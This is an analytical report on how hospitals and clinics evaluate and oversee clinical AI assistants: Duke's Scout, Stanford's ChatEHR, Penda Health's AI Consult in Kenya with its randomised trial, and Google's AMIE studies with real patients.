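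In its March 2026 white paper on AI safety, the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy concedes that users define the purpose of a broad tool each time they use it, but it makes the team that deploys the tool responsible for setting and testing the range of uses. This is sensible, but Duke's users wrote 46,485 distinct prompts in 11 months, so a team can test only a small sample.

A simple random sample can easily miss rare uses. Only 682 of the 80,465 Scout tasks (0.85%) were requests for a message to a patient or another outside reader. A random sample of 100 tasks has a 43% chance of containing none of them, and reviewers would need about 350 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one. These messages deserve particular attention because the patient who receives one may be unable to spot a mistake. Sorting requests by type and sampling each type separately, with extra reviews for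 risky ones, would be more efficient.

Yeh and colleagues argue against banning unapproved requests, although a ban would be simpler. They found that restrictions pushed staff to keep prompts in personal documents, where the hospital couldn't oversee them. They recommend letting anyone write tasks, logging every use and requiring more evidence as a task spreads. Staff still reuse many prompts on several patients without saving them as SmartTasks. These prompts accounted for 27% of logged use, compared with 19% for SmartTasks.

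### Predicting which answers users will reject

Another way to choose answers for review is to predict which ones users will dislike. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, built a model that makes this prediction before the assistant writes its answer. They don't name the assistant, but it is almost certainly ChatEHR, because the data come from Stanford clinics, the logs begin in the month ChatEHR launched, and the researchers include Nigam Shah, who leads the ChatEHR work.

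Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer. Of 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026, only 1.6% were rated. Removing incomplete entries and follow-up questions left 878 rated requests, a third of which users had rejected. The prediction model used the wording of the request, the user's role, the department and which language model would answer.

Its AUROC was 0.72 on 19 weeks of later requests, compared with 0.62 for the wording alone. Leaving out the wording and keeping the other three inputs gave almost the same result as using all four. The threshold could be set for different purposes, with these results:

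| Threshold | Requests flagged, out of 427 | Rejections caught, out of 168 | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 22 | 88% |
| Middle | 263 | 138 | 52% |
| Low | 415 | 167 | 40% |

Unell and colleagues suggest using the low threshold to trigger extra checks because it catches 99% of rejections. But it also flags 97% of all requests, so a hospital might as well check them all. The high threshold is more useful for choosing a few answers to examine, though it misses most rejections.

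Rejection is also an imperfect sign of error. A user may reject a correct answer because it is too long or lacks a detail, and may accept a wrong answer that looks plausible. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of 10 rated answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained of false information, and another said a summary left out a pacemaker and the reason for admission. The ratings don't show whether the nurse practitioners needed less detail or missed similar errors.

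A safeguard trained on rejections could therefore focus on departments with demanding users and neglect those where errors go unnoticed. Some staff also leave ratings more often than others. Residents used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it more often than most. A hospital should have experts check some accepted and unrated answers in every department, especially where complaints are unusually rare.

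### Central checks and departmental checks

One error at Duke shows why a hospital needs both kinds of check. In April 2026, clinicians testing a Scout task that drafts discharge summaries for hospital medicine found that it sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. No affected summary had entered a patient's chart. DIHI changed the task to copy medication details word for word and banned dose calculations. Other users who asked about doses lacked the same protection until DIHI added the rule to Scout's central instructions, which apply in every department.

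A hospital could divide the work like this:

| Central team | Each department |
|---|---|
| Test whether the assistant opens the right record and keeps patients' data separate | Choose test cases from its own patients, including difficult ones |
| Check that search, data feeds and citations work | Decide what the answer must contain for this task |
| Repeat standard tests after each change of model or instructions | Score the answers and judge how serious each error would be |
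| Log requests and answers, and trace affected patients after a fault | Decide who verifies the answer and how much time they need |
| Turn a fault found in one department into a fix for all | Report new uses and repeat the test when the workflow changes |

Departments have to judge how serious an error is because, as with the omitted apixaban, that depends on the setting. The scoring guide in DIHI's *Playbook Appendix of Tools* allows a "very good" accuracy score of 8 out of 10 when an answer lists a previous dose instead of the current one, if routine review would catch the error and treatment wouldn't change. An emergency department may have no such review at night. The guide also has a separate safety rating, and a single answer that could cause serious harm stops a SmartTask from being rolled out further until the team has found and fixed the cause.

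Duke requires more evidence as a SmartTask gains users. An individual may use one without testing it first but must verify every answer. Before a group of up to five people can share it, the department must score it on at least five patients. Use by 6 to 20 people requires at least 30 test runs and a central review, and wider use requires approval by the health system and continuing automated checks. The early stages can find only common errors, because the failure rate could still be as high as 45% after five successes in a row and 10% after 30. By August 2026, two of the 752 SmartTasks in use had completed the full process.

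None of these stages requires a new test when a task moves to another care setting. After five ward doctors have tested a summary, an emergency doctor could become its sixth user without a new test. Duke could close this gap by treating each new setting as a new task.

Changes made centrally can also invalidate a department's earlier tests. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire history and replaced it with a two-year window, mainly to save money. Nearly a third of tasks in May used the old option. Staff can still enter earlier dates by hand, but if they don't, Scout may miss a severe drug reaction from five years ago. Departments that tested their tasks on full histories should test them again.

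### Incident reporting and what smaller hospitals lack

Yeh and colleagues describe one other fault. In May 2026, DIHI found that part of Scout's search could fail midway, so Scout might write an answer without supporting evidence. DIHI moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added tests that run before every release. DIHI's own testing revealed this fault and the formal evaluation of a task revealed the dose error, so neither was found through a routine incident report.

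The study has no complete record of incidents, so the two known faults in 80,465 tasks can't be treated as an error rate. Before the system-wide launch, DIHI replaced informal reporting with a form inside Scout. Duke Health also has a hospital-wide reporting system in which staff can flag that AI may have played a part in an incident. According to the Duke-Margolis white paper, written partly by Duke Health's own AI governance staff, a clinical reviewer and a central monitor then investigate with the people responsible for the tool, record the cause and severity, and pass serious cases to senior leaders. A separate database holds complaints that aren't safety incidents, such as those about awkward workflows.

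The flag works only if the person reporting the incident knows that AI was involved. A clinic doctor who finds a wrong dose in a discharge letter may not know that Scout drafted it. Duke could reduce this problem by checking Scout's logs after each medication or diagnosis incident to see whether anyone had used Scout on that patient's record in the preceding days. A match wouldn't prove that Scout caused the error, but reviewers would know which of its answers to examine.

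The white paper recommends several other measures that don't depend on building a tool in-house:

- a searchable list of every clinical AI tool, with its purpose, its permitted users and a named person responsible for it;
- separate teams to deploy a tool and to oversee it, with as few people as possible on both;
- a plan for switching a tool off and continuing care without it;
- contracts that require vendors to announce changes that could affect safety.

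Smaller hospitals often lack the staff to do this. Stanford's report credits 110 people besides its authors, including engineers, project managers and clinical specialists. A small hospital may have nobody who can test a search system, interpret a vendor's accuracy figures or investigate an unexpected answer. Model fees are a minor obstacle, at about $1,500 a month for ChatEHR's chat in its first months and $131,000 for Scout over the whole study. The white paper warns of an "AI divide" unless smaller hospitals get technical support and infrastructure.

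Existing staff can do some of the work. The white paper describes how Bryan Health sends proposed tools to five groups, covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality and data, each with its own 12 questions. Their reviews can reveal that nobody is responsible for a tool or that its workflow is unsafe, but finding an error like Scout's wrong doses still requires testing the tool on real cases.

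Small hospitals also see too few cases to recognise rare errors. If an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a hospital with 200 requests a month would expect one about every five months, and staff might dismiss each as a fluke. Over 80,465 tasks, the same rate would produce about 80 mistakes. The white paper therefore suggests hospitals share results through a registry, like the one the American College of Radiology already runs for some imaging tools.

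DIHI is now inviting other health systems to pilot Scout, according to its web page *Scout*. These pilots could provide the first evidence of how well Scout works outside Duke. A useful pilot would repeat the blinded scoring on the new hospital's own records, with enough cases from its wards, clinics and emergency department to report results for each separately.

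## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics, its local tuning and its randomised trial

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes automatically as they write, whereas Scout and ChatEHR run on request. Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It comments on the notes but takes no action itself, so it is closer to a checker than to a full agent. Few clinical AI tools have such a detailed public record of how their owner adapted them, and even fewer have been tested in a randomised trial.

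Penda's clinics are open day and night and receive more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. These officers often have no senior doctor to consult.

### The version that officers had to request

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. An officer who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's record and chose one of several prompts, such as a short summary or a management plan. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that officers used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, with monthly use rising from 4% to 47%.

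In interviews, some officers said they saved the tool for complex or unclear cases. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, because an officer who is confident but wrong has no reason to click the button. Slow internet and advice that didn't suit Kenya also put officers off. The tool sometimes suggested drugs that weren't available there, and it misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

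In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had used this version. They judged that 99% of the advice followed local guidelines but that 7.8% contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Some errors came from missing local knowledge. The model read "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision", and it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

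Officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. One possible reason is that many of the most serious "harmful" responses endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes, so officers could follow them without changing a decision, as good advice usually required.

### When the second version runs

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically each time an officer finishes typing in an important field and moves on. These fields cover the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes this version's design and includes its prompts.

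Suppose an officer records that a four-year-old has a cough and difficulty breathing but doesn't enter a breathing rate. When she leaves the field, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o without the child's name, along with instructions for that stage of the visit. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- **Green** means no concern, and the officer sees a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that she can open or ignore.
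- **Red** means a critical concern, and a pop-up appears that she has to acknowledge before continuing.

In this case the alert is red, with advice to count the child's breaths and look for signs of distress. She can carry on without doing so. If she adds the missing information, the software checks the notes again. The child's family never deals with the AI, unlike patients who use AMIE, the Google system in the next section.

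### What Penda adjusted

Penda made most of these changes after watching officers use the tool, some of them before the rollout and some during its first month:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Alerts came when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the officer had explained the plan | The check runs as soon as the officer leaves a field |
| Acknowledging one alert started another check on unfinished notes, causing a chain of pop-ups | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
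| Officers waited because they couldn't tell whether an alert was coming | A green tick shows that the check has finished |
| Too many red alerts concerned missing details of the patient's history | Penda relaxed the threshold for history |
| The model asked for tests that the clinics didn't have | Penda added local information to the prompts |
| Many simultaneous requests slowed the responses | Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds |

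The prompts also summarise the relevant clinical guidelines and include rules for particular groups of patients, such as not expecting a blood pressure reading for children under 12.

Penda's thresholds consist of words and examples, which are harder to check than the sepsis alarm's numeric threshold. For a patient with a breathing complaint, one passage of the published vital signs prompt makes a missing breathing rate or oxygen level a yellow alert, while another makes it red. Testing the model on repeated cases could show which instruction it follows, but a clinic that copied the prompt might not notice the conflict.

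Penda also had to change how officers worked. Some had been writing their notes after the patient collected the medicine, too late for an alert to help, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool and discussed real cases in which an alert had helped.

Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. They told each officer their own rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. The rate started at 35–40% and fell to 20% among officers who had the tool. It stayed at about 40% among the others, for whom the software ran in silent mode. This suggests that officers began to respond to the alerts, but pressure to lower the rate might also lead an officer to follow a bad alert or add a phrase to the notes just to clear it.

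### The quality-improvement study of 2025

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared the 57 officers who had the tool with the 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits in total, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The first month was an induction period, and the main results come from the seven weeks after it:

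| Type of error | Fall in the first month | Fall in the main period (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 14% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

In the first month, the falls in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Korom and colleagues take the later improvement as evidence that coaching helped. That is plausible, but Penda had also made the tool faster and changed its prompts, so the study can't separate these effects. In either case, the improvement depended on alerts arriving in time and officers acting on them, as well as on the model.

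The size of the improvement is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. The published figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% and 29%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that such high baseline rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the result. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

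The doctors also saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool, compared with 490 without it. If an officer without the tool examined a child properly but didn't record it, the doctors could have counted an error that never happened.

Even when AI Consult's last check on treatment was green, the doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. For tests, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate.

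Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The typical visit took about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose officer had the tool. The tool's advice had not created a new risk in any of the 12 cases. But one of the seven patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died early in the induction period. The model had generated several red alerts that recommended checking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. Red alerts did not appear reliably on officers' screens at that stage, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

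### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, from Penda, the University of Birmingham and several other organisations, then ran a trial funded by the Gates Foundation. Nature Medicine published it in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Three of the 15 researchers worked for Penda, and two of those held stock options in it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who used the tool with one patient could apply its advice to later patients who were meant to be treated without it.

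Researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. The researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

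| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drugs without a positive test | 20% | 24% | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
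| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the outcome was less likely with the tool. None of these differences was statistically significant.

In the first row, failures were slightly more common with the tool, yet the odds ratio favours it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 90 patients with the tool and 585 without, while another contributed 1,088 with it and 401 without. The raw percentages therefore partly reflect differences between clinics, whereas the odds ratio adjusts for differences between clinics and officers. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the result is compatible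 with a useful benefit, no effect or a small increase in failures.

Family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the notes of officers with the tool more highly. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for completeness. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while the language model cost 4 cents per patient. The researchers had not planned the spending analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

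The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% neutral and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases, so officers left much good advice unused. The review can't measure how many dangerous errors the tool missed, because it covered only alerts that had appeared.

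The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none to AI Consult. By the 3/*n* rule, zero such events in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. The trial's summary calls the tool safe, but Agweyu and colleagues add that finding no difference between the groups doesn't prove the two kinds of care are equally safe.

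### Why fewer errors did not mean fewer treatment failures

The simplest explanation is that most of the errors had little effect within two weeks. The 2025 study implies that more than half of visits without the tool had a treatment error, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Infections and fevers were the most common diagnoses, and many such illnesses get better on their own. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes the same point about primary care in general.

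For example, a clinical officer might prescribe an antibiotic for a child's cold. A reviewer would correctly count this as an error, but the child would recover with or without the drug. A telephone call 14 days later would not reveal harm such as a contribution to antibiotic resistance.

Correcting an error can make an outcome look worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicines they feel they need. A patient who is correctly refused an antibiotic may be more likely to return with the same cough, which could count as a treatment failure.

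Rare outcomes also require very large trials. The researchers planned for about 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. If every failure resulted from a treatment error and failures fell by the same 13%, the rate would go from 2% to 1.74%. For two groups with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

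$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, and here it gives about 42,600 patients in each group. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the trial's plan multiplied the total by 1.5, which would raise it to about 128,000. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000 for detecting a meaningful difference. If only half of all failures resulted from treatment errors, the trial would need more than 500,000 patients.

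The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended and reassigned the officers, so many in the group without the tool had probably just been using it. Korom and colleagues had found signs that officers learned from the alerts. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%.

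Limited statistical power can't explain all the results, however. The trial found no sign of better antibiotic use or more diagnoses of high blood pressure, and these outcomes don't depend on rare events as deaths and admissions do. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the higher ratings may reflect better notes rather than better care. The results are consistent with some real improvement in care, some improvement only in the notes, and many errors that mattered little to short-term recovery, but the trial can't show how large each part was.

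### What could carry over to an emergency department or ward

The lessons about workflow are the most likely to carry over to hospitals. A hospital would also need alerts that arrive before staff act, interruptions only for serious problems, and a record of whether anyone responds. Silent mode would work in both settings and show how many alerts staff could expect. But these lessons are about how to introduce a checker, and they are not evidence that it would be safe in a hospital.

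The safety results don't carry over to emergencies, because the trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral and those who were too confused to consent. In an emergency department, a wrong or missed alert may matter most for these patients.

Timing would also be a problem, because AI Consult depends on officers writing notes before they act. A team treating a patient in shock gives drugs and fluids first and writes the notes afterwards, so the alert would come too late. Coaching can't solve this, since the team is right to treat the patient first. The hospital would have to trigger the check from something earlier, such as a drug order or a monitor reading. It would need new thresholds too, because a pop-up about an incomplete history could delay urgent treatment.

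Staff may also stop using the tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot of a different tool in a large hospital's emergency department. The pilot found that the tool could be introduced safely, but its use declined steadily over four weeks. Penda's experience suggests that a hospital should look for the cause before blaming staff, since it could be poor advice, slow responses or alerts at the wrong moment.

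On a ward, notes usually come before treatment changes, so the timing of AI Consult's checks fits better. But AI Consult reviews one visit at a time, while a ward patient's care runs over many days and involves several teams. A tool that checked only today's notes could fail to flag a drug that caused a reaction days earlier. The alerts might also add less where a pharmacist and a senior doctor already review the patient's treatment, or they might duplicate warnings from other software.

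A ward trial could measure the tool's effect on outcomes with far fewer patients. If 20% of ward patients had a treatment failure and the tool reduced that rate by 13%, the same calculation gives a total of about 10,600 patients, compared with 128,000 in Penda's clinics. The higher failure rate would also make harm easier to detect, and the trial would need rules for stopping early if harm appeared.

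## AMIE's path from simulated consultations to real patients

Unlike AI Consult, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews the patient itself and suggests possible diagnoses, so a mistake can reach the patient before any clinician sees it. Google tested AMIE first on actors, then on 100 real patients with a doctor watching every conversation, and has since begun a randomised trial.

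Silent mode would normally come between testing with actors and testing with real patients. The sepsis alarm and AI Consult could run silently because they read data that staff would have recorded anyway. AMIE gets its data by interviewing patients, so it can't run without their knowledge. Close supervision therefore had to replace silent mode.

### Consultations with actors

Medical schools examine students by having an actor play a patient with a scripted illness while examiners score the interview. Google tested AMIE the same way. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, report that AMIE matched or beat primary care doctors in these early tests. However, the doctors had to type their questions, which isn't how they usually work.

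*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) extended the test to repeat visits. AMIE and a group of 21 primary care doctors worked through the same 100 cases by text chat. Each case had three visits, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment as it progressed. One AMIE agent held the conversation while another consulted clinical guidelines and drew up the plan. Specialists judged AMIE's plan appropriate in 95% of cases at the first visit, 96% at the second and 98% at the third, compared with 72%, 80% and 81% for the doctors.

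The test suited AMIE because the cases reflected published guidelines and the specialists scored the plans partly on how well they followed those guidelines, though the doctors could look them up too. On a separate set of hard questions about medicines, with reference material available, AMIE answered only 57.9% correctly, though the doctors did worse at 47.8%.

Google has also built a version of AMIE that works by video. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes three agents that run side by side. One talks to the patient, one updates the diagnoses and plans what to ask, and one watches and listens for signs such as visible distress. Fifteen actors took part in 300 consultations, divided between AMIE on video, AMIE by text and ten doctors on video. Independent doctors rated AMIE on video about as highly as the ten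 doctors overall, and higher at eliciting physical signs and guiding the actors through an examination.

Palepu and Schaekermann acknowledge that they could include only conditions an actor can portray. An actor can limp or wince, but can't turn yellow with jaundice or have a dangerously low oxygen level, and these are signs that a video system most needs to notice or ask about. Actors also know what their case is about, while real patients may not, or may give the booking desk a different reason from the one that worries them. Because an actor goes home well whatever AMIE advises, these studies can count AMIE's errors but can't show how often those errors would injure patients.

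### The Boston study

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report AMIE's first test with real patients. It took place at a large primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for it. The patients had booked an urgent care visit, which here means a prompt appointment for a new problem that isn't an emergency. The study worked as follows:

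1. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient opened a text chat with AMIE on a computer. AMIE asked about the complaint, chose further questions according to the diagnoses it was considering, and summarised the history so that the patient could correct it.
2. AMIE listed possible diagnoses, with a disclaimer, as things to discuss with the clinician. If the patient asked, it also mentioned next steps the clinician might consider.
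3. A doctor watched the whole chat through a shared screen, then spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. Seven doctors took turns as supervisor.
4. Staff sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.
5. Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis.

The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

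- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- significant emotional distress caused by the chat;
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement;
- a request from the patient to end the session.

After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data, but found no reason to change the protocol. In all, 114 patients started a chat and 100 finished one. Of the other 14, seven had technical trouble or departed from the protocol, five had a system failure, and two turned out to have a complaint that the study excluded. Of the 100 who finished, 98 went on to their appointment.

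The supervisors stopped none of the chats. AMIE listed up to seven diagnoses for each patient, and the list included the final diagnosis or something very close to it for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three for 73 patients and was first for 55.

The 90% figure may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement. The clinic had sent AMIE's list to the clinicians making that judgement, and most of those who answered a survey had read it. If the list influenced them, the researchers were scoring AMIE partly against its own suggestions. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients, but the difference was not significant, and their illnesses may have been more straightforward. Accuracy was still high among the 46 patients with a confirming test.

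AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers stored without showing it to the patient or the clinician, so this part of the system ran in something like silent mode. Doctors then compared these plans with the clinicians' own, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, attribute the gap to AMIE's inability to examine the patients or read their records. The clinicians also had AMIE's transcript, so the comparison was between AMIE alone and clinicians with AMIE's help.

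AMIE's large lead over doctors in the Nature study's simulated consultations did not reappear with real patients in Boston. The Boston clinicians could see and examine their patients or speak to them by video, the cases did not come from guidelines, and Google had changed the system. It is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

Clinicians returned 60 surveys about their visits, and in 16 they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. In the other 44, they found it helpful 33 times and somewhat harmful once. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of these visits. The transcript is therefore useful, but it could also spread errors. Some supervisors worried about anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first diagnosis suggested.

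AMIE's confidence would not have helped much to catch such errors. It rose as the chats went on, and Brodeur and colleagues found no link between confidence and accuracy. A rule that sent only AMIE's uncertain cases to a doctor could therefore have let many wrong diagnoses through.

The study had no comparison group, and its registry entry, Beth Israel Lahey Health's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, classes it as observational. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam accept that it can't show how much AMIE improves on the usual workflow. The same limitation applies to the claim in the title of *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), which announced the peer-reviewed version in October. In interviews, clinicians described better-prepared patients and quicker rapport, but nobody measured the same things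 in patients who had not used AMIE.

### Stops and harms

By the 3/*n* rule, 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. A service holding 1,000 such chats a week could therefore need to stop up to 30 of them, even if its patients and supervisors were just like those in Boston.

Stops also don't measure harm. A patient who got bored and asked to leave would have counted as a stop without being any worse off. Harm could also occur without a stop. In a hypothetical case, a woman has a painful calf, and AMIE lists a strained muscle first and a blood clot fourth, which the supervisor considers reasonable. She is calm and thanks AMIE for its help. She then decides that a strain doesn't need a doctor and cancels her appointment, and a week later the clot travels to her lungs. Nothing in the chat would have met any of the four stopping criteria.

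Two of the Boston patients missed their appointments, one because the symptoms had gone and one because she was outside Massachusetts and could not legally have the telehealth visit. Their records showed that both later saw their clinician and had come to no harm. But the study's main safety measure was the number and type of stopped chats, not what happened to patients afterwards.

Supervisors could also correct an error without stopping the chat. Brodeur and colleagues report three such remarks. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), an article on the Lancet version, gives a higher count. It says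 supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement.

For a hospital that wants to run AMIE without a doctor watching, these remarks matter more than the stops, because nobody would be there to make them. Three remarks in 100 chats are compatible with a true rate as high as nearly 8%, and six with a rate as high as 11% to 12%, by the same 95% bound as the 3/*n* rule. Most of the remarks may have been unnecessary for patient safety. The study can't show whether they were, because every patient who needed a remark got one.

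The patients knew that a supervising doctor was watching, which may also have changed their behaviour. Brodeur and colleagues suggest it made them less likely to confront AMIE with claims from the internet, which can mislead a language model. The safety result therefore reflects both AMIE and the supervisor.

Having a doctor watch every chat would be far too expensive for routine use. Google has tested a cheaper arrangement with actors playing patients, in which AMIE only takes the history, then sends its diagnoses and plan to a doctor to review later. That would prevent AMIE from giving patients bad advice directly, but it would not help a patient who types that the pain has spread to his arm and who needs an answer within minutes.

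### Who was not in the study

Each restriction on who could take part limits what the Boston results can support elsewhere:

| Group left out | Brodeur and colleagues' reason | What the study therefore can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who needed emergency care | Clinic staff had already directed them elsewhere | Whether AMIE recognises an emergency and sends the patient to hospital |
| Patients with mental health complaints | Earlier simulations had not validated AMIE for them | Whether AMIE responds safely to someone who is suicidal, or makes distress worse |
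| Patients with a known pregnancy | Limits set by the ethics board | Whether AMIE allows for causes of pain and risks from medicines that are specific to pregnancy |
| Patients whose primary language was not English | None given | How often AMIE misunderstands symptoms described in a second language or through translation |
| Patients without a laptop or desktop computer | The supervisor had to see the screen | How AMIE works for people who have only a phone |
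| Patients new to the practice, or with several complaints | None given | How AMIE copes when nobody knows the patient or the problem is hard to pin down |

The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits during the study. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer chats, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long medication lists and complicated histories. Complicated histories also give AMIE more chances to make mistakes.

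The gap in the first row of the table is the most serious one for a telehealth line or an emergency department. Brodeur and colleagues state that AMIE's ability to handle emergencies in practice remains unstudied. Two of the three supervisor remarks concerned this ability, so the doctors were supplying a skill that the study could not test in AMIE.

Even if it had admitted emergencies, a study of the same size would have been too small to show how often AMIE misses them. If 1% of callers have an emergency, 100 callers include about one. To show that AMIE misses no more than 5% of emergencies, researchers would need about 60 emergencies without a single miss, which would require following roughly 6,000 unscreened callers.

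Restricting who may use AMIE also won't, alone, keep a hospital to the tested population. Two of the 114 people who started a chat had a complaint related to pregnancy or mental health, although their recorded reason for visiting was different. At that rate, 10,000 chats would include about 175 such patients. AMIE would have to notice when a conversation moves beyond its approved use and hand the patient to a clinician. Researchers can test this with actors who first complain of a sore throat and only later mention that they are pregnant or want to die.

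### One name, several systems

The Boston clinic used a different version of AMIE from the one in the Nature study. The earlier version combined a model given additional training for the task with the agent that consulted guidelines. For Boston, Google used its general Gemini 2.5 Pro model without extra medical training. The team rewrote the prompts and conversation stages for pre-appointment interviews, using clinicians' feedback and practice chats with AI-simulated patients. They also had AMIE present its diagnoses tentatively and leave treatment to the clinic.

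Halfway through, after 50 chats, the team changed the system again. Responses had become too slow, so they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Brodeur and colleagues expected only a minimal loss of quality, and they may be right, but the headline figures pool the two models. With about 50 chats each, the upper bound on the stop rate is about 6% for either model alone.

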